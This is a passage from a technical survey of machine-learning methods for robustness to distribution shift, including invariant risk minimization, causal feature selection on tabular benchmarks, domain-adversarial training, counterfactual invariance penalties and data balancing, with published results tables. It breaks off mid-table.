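Later variants fix parts of this. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) makes a small change to V-REx that amounts to penalizing the standard deviation of the losses instead of their variance. This gives the penalty a firmer theoretical basis and comes with a rule for setting its strength. In the paper's experiments, the method recovers an invariant predictor under certain conditions.

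Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, address a different problem. A representation can satisfy the invariance condition while capturing only some of the causes, and may then fail when the others shift. Their method learns one representation meant for the causes and another for the effects, and requires the two together to retain all the information about the label. An extra penalty encourages the two to be independent among examples with the same label. If both this independence and the invariance condition hold exactly, the first representation provably contains all the causes and nothing else.

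The independence follows from their causal graph, in which causes influence effects only through the label. A risk factor that also directly affects a test result would violate it. Salaudeen and Koyejo acknowledge that the method can also fail when the effects alone happen to give an invariant predictor, because the representation meant for the causes could then learn the effects, and vice versa. The example with s = 1 and s = 0.5 has this problem, since an IRM-style penalty is zero for both X1 and (2/3)X2.

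## Causal features against all features on real datasets

Some medical researchers choose predictors by their causal role. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024), which covers clinical prediction models, describes one approach that keeps only the causes of an outcome. Another keeps the outcome's Markov blanket, a set of features that makes all the others redundant and usually includes effects as well as causes. According to the review, such selection helps a model work in new settings, partly because it tends to avoid variables that differ between settings.

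Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models using only causal features with models using all available features on 16 prediction tasks. On every task, the models using all features had the best accuracy in a new domain, up to statistical error. This result started a dispute about whether causal selection is bad advice or the available datasets are a poor test of it.

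### Earlier comparisons of training methods

Earlier benchmarks compared training methods rather than sets of features. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used their test suite, DomainBed, to compare methods for generalizing to new domains, including IRM and risk extrapolation, on image datasets. According to Nastl and Hardt's summary, no method systematically beat ERM. In 2023, Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt found much the same for tabular data using the TableShift benchmark.

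Results for causal methods are more favorable on images, but they come from the methods' own developers. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that most methods only match ERM on WILDS, another benchmark of distribution shifts, while its causally motivated method improves on ERM for almost all the datasets. Salaudeen and Koyejo report that their method is only competitive on average accuracy but beats every baseline in the worst domain. Accuracy in the worst domain is more relevant here because the theoretical guarantee for causal predictors concerns the worst case.

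### How Nastl and Hardt set up the test

The 16 tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and 14 of them come from TableShift. In each task, a model trains on some domains and predicts in another. The income model, for example, predicts for New England after training on the rest of the United States. The unemployment model predicts for people without a high school diploma, and the voting model predicts for the South.

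Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the target and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for. The arguably causal set adds features that may also be affected by the target, and features whose influence is plausible but uncertain. Anticausal features are those that the target almost certainly affects, with no good case for the reverse. The diabetes task has 25 features:

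| Set | Number of features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Sex, education, marital status, former smoking |
| Arguably causal | 17, including the 4 above | Obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol, mental health |
| Anticausal | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, current health insurance |

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain, so obesity is only arguably causal. Health insurance counts as an effect because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

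The standard models included boosted decision trees, such as XGBoost, and several kinds of neural network. On tasks with at least two large enough training domains, Nastl and Hardt also used IRM, risk extrapolation and other methods that compare domains. For each method and feature set, they tried 50 hyperparameter settings and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. Data from the new domain were therefore not used for tuning, unlike in the Colored MNIST experiments. Results on the new domain did help determine which methods were used in the final comparison, which takes the best-performing ones for each feature set, but this applied equally to all the sets. The main results required training about 42,000 models, and further checks required another 468,000.

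### All features won on every task

On all 16 tasks, models using all features had the best accuracy, within error bars, in both the training domains and the new one. Models using the arguably causal features did at least as well as those using only the causal features on every task. On seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the more common label.

The size of the advantage varied a lot. In Nastl and Hardt's plots of accuracy in the new domain, always guessing the more common label scores about 60 percent on the income task, and using all features scores about 80 percent. On unemployment, the corresponding figures are about 95 and 96 percent. On diabetes, every feature set scores roughly 83 percent, so that task is of little use for comparing them. The feature sets themselves also sometimes differ very little. For sepsis, the arguably causal set contains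 39 of the 40 features.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, reused these feature groups on TableShift data. Their average accuracies in new domains, in percent, were:

| Training method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Worst-group training | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
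| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

These averages use five random hyperparameter settings without tuning, so small differences mean little. But nearly all of XGBoost's gain comes from adding the arguably causal features, and three of the five methods do slightly worse when given all features. The evidence against using only the strictly causal features is therefore much stronger than the evidence for including features with no plausible causal role.

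Nastl and Hardt also tested whether causal features make accuracy more stable, even if lower, by measuring how much it drops from the training domains to the new domain. The drop was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features on seven tasks. Causal features did better only on hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the more common label.

This comparison is less informative about causal mechanisms than it looks. On the income task, always predicting the more common label is about 68 percent accurate in the training domains and 60 percent accurate in New England. This eight-point drop comes only from a change in how common high incomes are. A model with weak features that mostly predicts the common label will show a similar drop, whether or not its features have a stable relationship with income.

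Adding effects of the target (anticausal features) to the causal features also improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks that had such effects. Used alone, the effects predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. We would expect the improvement if the effects help to interpret the causes and their mechanisms change only moderately, as with X2 in the earlier linear example.

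Sorting the features involved judgment, so Nastl and Hardt also tested whether sorting mistakes could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features on each of 14 tasks. The full set lost only on ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. Every subset that beat it lacked the feature recording which skill the question tests. The mix of skills differs greatly between schools, so dropping this feature helped in new schools. But the skill a question tests is one of the clearest causes in the study, so this exception does not favor causal selection either.

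### IRM, risk extrapolation and causal discovery

On the eight tasks with enough training domains for the causal training methods, none of these methods did better than a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the causal feature selections on three of these tasks, and risk extrapolation's was on four. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have learned representations similar to the causal feature selections, or may have had little predictive power.

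Reddy and colleagues' tuned results point to the second explanation for IRM. They tried 100 hyperparameter settings per method and task, again choosing between them on data from the training domains. The accuracies in percent were:

| Task | Neural network, training domains | Neural network, new domain | IRM, training domains | IRM, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 82.9 | 81.5 | 67.9 | 60.2 |
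| Food stamps | 84.7 | 82.0 | 80.9 | 78.0 |
| Unemployment | 97.3 | 96.0 | 96.6 | 94.8 |

IRM scored the same in all five repeat runs on each of these tasks, as it would if it always predicted the more common label. Its income scores also match those of a constant prediction. If IRM was making constant predictions, its penalty had removed the useful information along with the unstable information.

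Causal discovery algorithms, which try to infer causes from the data, rarely returned any. Invariant causal prediction suited six tasks, but on four of them no subset of features passed its test. It reported no causes for the voting task. For the unemployment task, it reported a person's recent work and their relationship to the head of the household, but Nastl and Hardt regard recent work as an effect of unemployment.

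Two other algorithms, PC and FCI, test which variables are independent of each other and use the results to infer parts of a causal graph. PC found causes on four of 14 tasks and FCI on one. For diabetes, both identified high blood pressure as a cause, but Nastl and Hardt had classified it as an effect. No set of features selected by these algorithms predicted better than the full set.

### When the "causal" features shift

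Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the tasks do not meet the conditions under which causal features should help. They examined the three datasets where using all features had the largest advantage: income, public health coverage and voting. Nastl and Hardt's appendix plots how much each feature's relationship with the label changes between domains. This relationship changed the most for many features labeled causal, including race and place of birth in the income data and age in the public coverage data, while it changed little or not at all for many non-causal features.

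A model benefits from using any feature whose relationship with the label is stable, whatever the feature's causal role. This explains why models using all features could outperform models using only causal ones. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the unstable "causal" features were either misclassified as causal or confounded by variables missing from the data.

A plot that considers features one at a time can also show a shift when the mechanism is unchanged and every cause is in the dataset. For example, income may depend on place of birth and education through the same mechanism in every region. If education levels among people born in a given country differ between regions, the relationship between place of birth and income will differ too.

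Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which causal selection wins. They generated data from

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. A regression on all features beat one on x alone when s stayed at 1 in the test data, but lost when s changed to −1.

The equation shows how large the change must be. Suppose the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise also has variance 1, and B is the sum of the squared weights in b. With enough training data, the expected squared errors are:

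- x alone: 1 + s²B
- all features: 1 + (1 − s)²B

The all-features model does better whenever s is above 1/2, so dropping r helps only if the non-causal relationship loses more than half its strength.

The simulation shows that relying on a relationship that reverses harms prediction, but it doesn't show that non-causal relationships are the ones that reverse. The features r enter the equation for y exactly as causes would, so the results would be the same if r were a cause whose effect reversed.

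The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt explicitly accept the theory but question whether its assumptions are realistic. Machlanski and colleagues' analysis supports them, since it found the assumptions violated in the three datasets examined. Nastl and Hardt add that social scientists seldom expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes may improve learning in Tennessee but do much less in California.

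Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the test. Machlanski and colleagues fault Nastl and Hardt for not checking that features were stable before calling them causal. Such a check would make it a fairer test of the theory. But someone building a model cannot check stability in a domain that has no labels yet, and has to choose features from background knowledge, as Nastl and Hardt did. Their study is good evidence about choosing features this way, but it cannot establish how a predictor with all the true causes would perform, because the datasets almost certainly lack some of them. For hospital mortality, for example, the causal set contains five of the 7,491 features.

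### Hidden confounding as an explanation

Reddy and colleagues propose that hidden confounding explains both why models trained on all features outperform those trained only on causal features and why ERM is hard to outperform. In their account, an unobserved variable U affects both the features and the label, and its distribution differs between environments. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and whether a household receives food stamps. A change in U can then simultaneously shift the features, the label and the relationship between them.

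One of their simulations uses the equations

- X = 0.3U + noise
- Y = X − 2U + noise

The effect of X on Y is +1. But in an environment where the average of U is one unit higher, the average of X is 0.3 higher and the average of Y is 1.7 lower. A regression that pools the environments can therefore give X a negative coefficient. In a similar simulation, Reddy and colleagues found that IRM, V-REx and worst-group training made the same mistake as ERM. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean, recovered the correct sign. Adding features affected by U improved predictions further, because they act as proxies for U. Such proxies need not cause Y, which would explain why non-causal features help.

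Their theory goes further and claims that, under hidden confounding, a model should learn relationships specific to each environment. Let Φ be the model's representation of the features, E the environment and Ŷ the prediction, and let I(A; B) be the mutual information between A and B, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Reddy and colleagues derive

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | E) − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ)

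The first term on the right is what the representation reveals about the label within environments, and the second is what the prediction fails to use. When the features cause the label, the proof relies on two inequalities:

- I(Φ; E | Y) ≥ I(Φ; E)
- I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | Φ)

But I(Φ; E) − I(Φ; E | Y) always equals I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | Φ). The first inequality requires this difference to be at most zero, and the second requires it to be at least zero, so both can hold only if it is zero. The causal graph does not guarantee this, so the formula needs an extra assumption. The proof for the case where the label causes the features has the same problem.

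The evidence from real data is also indirect. Reddy and colleagues estimated several kinds of shift in eight TableShift datasets and found every kind in every dataset. They take this as a sign of hidden confounding, but the same shifts would appear if several ordinary mechanisms changed together. Their estimates of concept shift, I(Y; E | X), are also too large to be correct. They lie between about 1.9 and 2.1 for seven of the eight datasets, but a binary label contains at most one bit of information. They asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest candidate confounders, which gave them hypotheses to test but no measurements. Hidden confounding remains plausible, and the simulations show how it could produce the observed pattern, but nobody has yet shown that it does so in these datasets.

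### Can these benchmarks reveal a benefit?

The turtle example shows how a model that uses the background can still do better on a benchmark that contains a real shift. The feet-only model gets about 900 answers right. The mixed model, which uses the background only when the feet are out of view, gets more right than that when the background matches the species 90 percent of the time. If the match rate falls to 60 percent in a new collection, it still gets 920 right. It does worse than the feet-only model only when the rate falls below 50 percent, where the correlation has reversed.

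Machlanski and colleagues also make the point that a small shift may not be enough to remove a spurious predictor's advantage. They link this to a condition that Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) call spurious correlation reversal. Without a reversal, models that do better in the training domains may also do better in new ones. If this holds for all models, a benchmark cannot show a benefit from a method that gives up some training accuracy for stability. The tasks in Nastl and Hardt's study fit this pattern, since the same feature set was the most accurate in both the training and new domains every time.

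The tasks may still be suitable. Their domains are real regions, schools and groups of patients, and if correlations seldom reverse between such domains, a benchmark without reversals accurately reflects ordinary use. Nastl and Hardt argue that it is up to supporters of causal methods to provide real datasets where these methods succeed. In their simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy in a new domain only when the shift was large and confined to the anticausal features.

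Nastl and Hardt do point to two medical cases where causal reasoning might help. In one, researchers trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Accuracy fell sharply when the hospital changed its record system in 2008, but held up well if experts had first grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts. Nastl and Hardt count this as support for causal modeling only if those concepts reflect causal relationships.

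The other case concerns a model for deciding which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. In the training data, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this correlation might recommend treating asthma patients at home, without the care that had kept them alive. The correlation could then reverse, as the argument for causal prediction requires. But the training data came from inpatients at 78 hospitals and include no outcomes for patients treated at home, so they can't be used to test whether a causal model would predict those outcomes better than an ordinary one.

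## Training penalties that make a model ignore a nuisance factor

Researchers can't remove water from a photograph by dropping a column, as they could with tabular data, so keeping a neural network from using the background requires changing the training objective. One option is to penalize any information about the nuisance factor, here the background, in the network's internal representation or predictions.

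### Training against a domain classifier

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, applied this idea to domain adaptation. In this setting, the training data consist of labeled examples from a source environment and unlabeled examples from the target environment, where people will use the model. For example, a company might have labeled movie reviews and want to classify book reviews that nobody has labeled. The network has three parts:

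- The feature extractor turns an input x into a representation r(x).
- The label predictor guesses the label from r(x).
- The domain classifier guesses from r(x) whether x came from the source or the target.

Let L be the label predictor's average loss on source examples, and let D₁ and D₂ be the domain classifier's average losses on source and target examples. The objective is

E = L − λ (D₁ + D₂)

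Training adjusts the feature extractor and label predictor to lower E, and the domain classifier to raise it. The domain classifier therefore gets better at telling the environments apart, while the feature extractor removes the information the classifier uses to do so. This is the penalty from the survey by Liu and colleagues, with the environment as the variable d.

A gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier lets standard software train both at once, with opposing goals. The layer leaves the representation r(x) unchanged during prediction. When training sends corrections back from the domain classifier to the feature extractor, the layer flips their sign, so corrections that would have made the representation more useful to the classifier make it less useful.

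The method is based on an earlier theorem by Ben-David and colleagues. Apart from sampling error, the target error is at most the sum of three terms: the source error, a measure of how well a classifier can distinguish the environments, and the lowest combined error a single classifier could achieve across both environments. Training reduces the first two terms, but it can increase the third by changing the representation. The third term depends on target labels, which are unavailable during training.

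### When label frequencies differ

Suppose turtles appear in half of the source photographs and 90 percent of the target photographs. If the representation has the same distribution in both environments, so do the predictions, and a model that answers "turtle" for a share q of the source photographs does so for the same share of the target photographs. Its error rate is then at least |q − 0.5| in the source and |0.9 − q| in the target, and these add up to at least 0.4. A model that makes no mistakes in the source must therefore be wrong on at least 40 percent of the target photographs, even if the feet are enough to identify every animal.

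Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version of this result for two labels:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (d(Y) − d(r))²

Here d(Y) is the distance between the two environments' label distributions, and d(r) is the distance between their distributions of r(x). Both distances range from 0 to 1, and the theorem applies when d(Y) is at least as large as d(r). For the turtle example with perfect alignment, it shows that the combined error is at least about 0.07. This bound is much weaker than what the direct calculation gives, but the theorem also covers imperfect alignment.

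Alignment can fail even when the label frequencies are equal. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is correct for every input in both environments. A representation that adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs spreads both environments evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can tell them apart. But every point then has opposite labels in the two environments, so any classifier's source and target errors add up to 1.

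When Zhao and colleagues trained domain-adversarial networks on pairs of digit datasets, target accuracy rose quickly and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept improving.

In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed matching the representation separately within each label. A perfect classifier satisfies this condition whatever the label frequencies. The target has no labels to match on, but its label frequencies can be estimated from the classifier's predictions. Suppose the classifier correctly identifies 90 percent of each species in the source and labels 82 percent of the target pictures "turtle". If its accuracy on each species is the same in the target, the share p of turtles there satisfies 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.82, so p = 0.9. Turtles make up half of the source, so source turtles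 get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in the domain classifier's loss, and source tortoises get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested this on two digit datasets, and then made the label frequencies differ by keeping only 30 percent of the source examples for half of the digits. Average target accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | Original source | Reduced source |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.2 | 75.7 |
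| Domain-adversarial training | 93.2 | 83.2 |
| The same, with the domain loss weighted by true label ratios | 95.3 | 94.4 |

With estimated ratios, which also weighted the label loss, accuracy on the reduced source was about 92.5 percent. All these figures are the best target accuracy reached at any point in training. Without target labels, there would be no way to know when to stop, so the unweighted method might do worse in practice than in the table.

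### Counterfactual invariance

Matching within each label is not always right either. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) showed that the choice depends on the causal graph. They studied stress tests, in which a tester changes an irrelevant detail of an input, for example by replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food", and checks whether the prediction changes.

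Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if the nuisance factor Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

with probability 1. The definition compares versions of the same example, whereas invariant risk minimization (IRM) compares environments. One training environment is therefore enough, provided the data record Z or a stand-in for it.

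Nobody can check this property directly in ordinary data, because each photograph has only one background. To find a consequence that can be tested in data, Veitch and colleagues divide the input into three parts. The examples below are a causal task (predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful) and an anticausal task (predicting the species in a photograph).

| Part of the input | Review (Z is its sentiment) | Photograph (Z is the background) |
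|---|---|---|
| Not affected by Z | The topic | The feet |
| Affected by Z, with no causal link to the label | "Great" instead of "bad" | The water |
| Entangled: affected by Z and causally linked to the label | Extra detail from an enthusiastic reviewer | The animal's shadow on the ground |

In the causal task, the entangled part affects the label, while in the anticausal task, the label affects the entangled part. This division is a reasoning tool, so nobody has to locate the parts in the text or pixels. Veitch and colleagues prove that, for discrete Z, a predictor is counterfactually invariant if and only if it depends only on the part that Z does not affect.

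### Which independence to require

An invariant predictor must therefore be independent of Z in the same way as the part of the input that Z does not affect. The causal graph determines the form of this independence.

In anticausal data, an animal's species affects its feet and is correlated with the background. Feet and background are therefore dependent overall, but independent among animals of the same species. So if a model ignores the background, its prediction f(X) must be independent of the background Z given the species Y.

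In causal data with confounding, a review's topic affects its helpfulness votes, and a third variable, such as the type of product, affects both sentiment and votes. Topic and sentiment are independent overall, but the number of votes is a collider, so they become dependent when we compare only reviews with equally many votes. Training must therefore require f(X) to be independent of Z overall rather than given Y.

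In causal data with selection, whether a review enters the dataset might depend on its votes and sentiment. This makes topic and sentiment dependent through votes, and holding votes fixed removes the dependence. The requirement is again that f(X) be independent of Z given Y. It holds only if the association is purely spurious, meaning that once we know Z and the part of the input that Z does not affect, the rest of the input adds no information about Y. Otherwise the entangled part of the input would give sentiment another route to votes, and holding votes fixed would create a dependence along that route.

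If Z is a protected attribute, overall independence is demographic parity, and independence given the label is equalized odds.

In the turtle photographs, requiring the wrong kind of independence can cause many errors. A classifier that identifies every animal by its feet labels as turtles 90 percent of the pictures with a blue background and 10 percent of the others. It satisfies independence given the species but violates overall independence. Any classifier that satisfies overall independence gets at least 400 of the 1,000 pictures wrong, by the same calculation as for domain-adversarial training.

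All three results assume that the unaffected part has no further link with Z. Suppose older turtles have larger flippers and live farther out at sea. Flipper size and background would then be dependent even among turtles, and the penalty would discourage the model from using flipper size. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is too conservative in such cases.

Methods for environment labels and methods for Z may enforce the same independence, but Veitch and colleagues call this match "essentially a coincidence". The label and Z are not interchangeable. If Z is a review's score and the environment is the website it came from, there is no reason to expect that the review's quality would have been the same on another website.

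### A penalty based on the distance between distributions

To enforce the chosen independence, Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. It is the largest difference between their averages of the same function, over a chosen class of smooth functions. It can be calculated from a similarity score k(u, v), which is close to 1 for similar values and close to 0 for very different ones:

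MMD² = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2E[k(u, v)]

Here u and u′ are independent draws from one distribution, and v and v′ are independent draws from the other. If the two distributions are the same, pairs drawn across them are on average as similar as pairs drawn within each, so the result is zero.

For a binary Y and Z, there are two penalties:

- The marginal penalty is the MMD between predictions for examples with Z = 0 and predictions for examples with Z = 1.
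- The conditional penalty makes this comparison separately for Y = 0 and Y = 1 and adds the results.

Training minimizes the usual classification loss plus λ times one of these penalties. The marginal penalty suits causal data with confounding, and the conditional penalty suits the other two cases. An adversarial network could enforce the same independence in place of MMD.

### Performance under correlation shift

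Veitch and colleagues consider new environments in which the confounder's distribution or the selection rule differs, while the causal relationships and the label frequencies stay the same. They prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss in training also has the lowest expected loss of all invariant predictors in the new environment. The theorem covers squared error and the usual classification loss.

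Anticausal data require no further condition, because the best invariant predictor estimates P(Y | unaffected part), which is proportional to P(unaffected part | Y)P(Y), and neither factor changes. For causal data with selection, the association must be purely spurious. For causal data with confounding, the association must also be purely spurious, and the unaffected part and the confounder must contribute separately and additively to Y. If topic mattered more for books than for shoes, for example, the contributions would not be additive, and a change in the mix of products would change the relationship between topic and votes.

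The theorem compares invariant predictors only with each other, and a predictor that is not invariant may be better in every environment. Suppose the input is 1 when Y and Z are both 1, and 0 otherwise. An input of 1 means that Y = 1, but an invariant predictor cannot use this information, because changing Z to 0 would change the input to 0 and the prediction must stay the same.

Veitch and colleagues also give conditions under which the best invariant predictor has the smallest worst-case loss of all predictors. The association between Z and the label must be purely spurious, the entangled part must add no information about the label, and every value of Z must occur with more than one label. Under these conditions, a predictor that uses Z to reduce its loss under one correlation does worse when the correlation reverses.

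### Tests on text

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties by training BERT, a pretrained language model, on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry. In the first experiment, the label was whether a review was positive, and Z determined which of two meaningless suffixes they added to common words such as "the". Z matched the label in 30 percent of the training reviews. Swapping the suffixes in any review gives an exact counterfactual version of it.

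The task is anticausal, since reviewers write the text to explain their score. With the conditional penalty, the share of predictions that changed when the suffixes were swapped fell to 1.4 percent, with little effect on accuracy. With the marginal penalty, the share fell no lower than 2.8 percent, and strong penalties greatly reduced accuracy. Exact marginal independence limits accuracy to 80 percent, because 30 percent of reviews with one suffix were positive and 70 percent with the other.

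In two further tasks, Z was each review's star rating, a stand-in for sentiment. In the causal task, the label was whether readers had voted the review helpful. In the anticausal task, it was whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. To imitate a change in sentiment, the researchers swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to these swaps in both tasks, while the marginal penalty made them more sensitive in the anticausal task.

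The researchers then varied how often the rating matched the label, which was again 30 percent of the time in training. In the helpfulness task, the model without a penalty did worse than chance when the rate was 80 percent. In both tasks, the matching penalty gave the best accuracy in the worst test environment but lowered accuracy under training conditions.

The researchers created the correlation in the helpfulness task artificially, by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful. The rating therefore affected the label directly, so the setup only imitates confounding.

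In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the label records whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Contradictions often contain a negation word such as "not", a correlation that the researchers did not create, so Z was the presence of such a word. The task is anticausal because annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label. Veitch and colleagues measured accuracy in the worst of the six groups defined by label and negation. The conditional penalty greatly improved it with little loss of overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not help. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer to every input, which satisfies any independence condition but reduces accuracy in the worst group to zero.

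These results support matching the penalty to the causal structure, but they do not show how to choose λ. The plots show models trained with many values of λ, and someone with data from only one environment would have to pick a value without seeing how the distribution shifts.

### Why independence does not guarantee invariance

Suppose a camera prints the date on half of all photographs, regardless of species and background. A model answers "turtle" if a picture has either a blue background or a date, but not both. It gives this answer for half of the pictures of each species on each background, so both penalties are zero, even though changing the background of any picture would reverse the model's answer.

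Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved that no set of independences limits how often a binary prediction would change if Z changed. In their simplest example, only Z and random noise affect the prediction. If the prediction is 1 with the same probability p for both values of Z, the share of predictions that would change with Z can be anywhere from 0 to twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. For p = 0.5, the data are consistent with every prediction changing and with none changing.

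The same formula shows that high accuracy in every group limits how often changing the nuisance factor can change a model's answer. Independence alone does not guarantee such a limit. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90 percent of turtles on either background, and among turtles the background is unrelated to the rest of the picture. Changing the background can then change its answer for at most 20 percent of turtles. This limit may help explain the low rates in the suffix experiment.

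Fawkes and Evans also show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant functions are those that use no variable affected by Z. If Z affects every input variable, as a change of background might affect every pixel in an image, only a constant prediction is invariant. But "almost all" refers to models with arbitrary probabilities, and real mechanisms can have special structure that allows useful invariant predictors. In the suffix experiment, for example, Z alters the words, but a predictor can remove the suffix and recover the original word.

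Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that independence is not the same as invariance, and regard it as in some sense the closest substitute that observational data allow. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies their approach to models that score a language model's responses, with response length as Z, and also describes independence as necessary but not sufficient for invariance. It notes that true counterfactual examples are hard to obtain, because it is very difficult to halve a response's length without changing anything else.

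Enforcing invariance does not ensure that the learned features predict the label. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) constructs problems in which many directions in the input space are invariant but useless for prediction. A penalty on dependence alone would not rule out any of them, so the paper scores directions on both invariance and predictive power.

The MMD penalties also need a value of Z for every training example. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes a method that trains on generated counterfactual inputs and needs no group labels. It leaves higher-dimensional datasets and large language models to future work.

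## Reweighting, balancing and removing training examples

A training penalty works against a correlation that is still in the data. Joint balancing removes the correlation itself, by reweighting or resampling the examples so that the label Y and the nuisance factor Z become independent. Each example gets the weight

P(Y)P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

which is how common its combination of label and nuisance factor would be under independence, divided by how common it actually is. Half of the turtle photographs show turtles and half have a blue background, so under independence each of the four combinations would make up 25 percent of the set. The two common combinations each make up 45 percent and get a weight of 0.25/0.45 = 0.56. The two rare ones each make up 5 percent and get a weight of 5. Every combination then counts as 250 pictures, so the background no longer predicts the species.

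Reweighting makes training noisier, because 100 rare pictures now carry half the total weight. The effective sample size, a standard measure, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000²/2,778, so the 1,000 pictures are worth about 360 equally weighted ones. Discarding pictures until each combination has 50 would leave only 200. If the set had no tortoises on blue, neither approach could balance it.

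Balancing only the labels or only the backgrounds is much less effective. Neither would change the turtle set, because its species and backgrounds are already evenly split. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, prove that balancing labels can make the nuisance factor less balanced. For example, another set might have 100 turtles, all on blue, and 300 tortoises, 100 of them on blue. Half of its pictures have a blue background, but giving the two species equal total weight raises that share to two thirds.

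### Balancing under different causal graphs

Schrouff and colleagues tested joint balancing on tasks whose causal graphs they had built. In the table, a group is a combination of label and nuisance factor, and worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy in any group. All figures are percentages.

| Task and training data | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy with no correlation | Worst-group accuracy with no correlation |
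|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, correlated | 93.7 | 71.7 | 38.0 |
| Digits, jointly balanced | 87.1 | 88.0 | 83.6 |
| Reviews, only labels balanced | 65.8 | 55.8 | 9.2 |
| Reviews, jointly balanced | 57.4 | 58.3 | 39.9 |
| Digits with a second factor, jointly balanced | 76.9 | 64.7 | 55.5 |
| Digits with an entangled signal, jointly balanced | 90.3 | 67.2 | 0.0 |

In the basic digit task, the label is whether a handwritten digit is below or above 5, and Z determines whether red or blue noise covers the top of the image. The task is anticausal, and the correlation between Z and the label is purely spurious. Balancing worked well, and the researchers could no longer recover the color of the noise from the network's internal representation.

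The review task is causal and involves predicting helpfulness votes on Amazon reviews, with meaningless suffixes as Z, as in Veitch and colleagues' first experiment. Schrouff and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy from 65.8 to 57.4 percent as a major drawback of joint balancing. But part of the higher accuracy came from using the suffixes, and the jointly balanced model was slightly more accurate on data where the suffixes and votes were uncorrelated.

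The second factor was a green cross in the top left or top right of the image, correlated with both the label and the noise. After the label was balanced against the noise, the cross still predicted the label, so the model could use it as a shortcut.

In the entangled task, the noise had one color if the label or Z was 1, and a second color if both were 0. The second color therefore guaranteed the label 0, even in balanced data. A model that learned this would misclassify every test image with the second color and the label 1, which would explain the worst-group accuracy of zero.

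Schrouff and colleagues also give conditions under which the best predictor on balanced data remains the best under every correlation shift. The part of the input that Z does not affect must be independent of Z given the label and must contain all the information the input has about the label. Anticausal tasks with a purely spurious correlation generally meet both conditions, but most causal tasks do not because the label is a collider. The theorem applies only to the best possible predictor, so a network with a poor internal representation can still fail on data that meets the conditions.

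### Why balancing is not the same as deleting an arrow

It is natural to think of a balanced dataset as one from a world where whatever linked Y and Z never existed. Schrouff and colleagues prove that this is wrong in general. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 400 reviews of two types of product, and that reviews of one type are all positive and reviews of the other all negative. Both the product type and the topic affect how many reviews readers find helpful:

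| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Practical topic | 90 of 100 helpful | 50 of 100 helpful |
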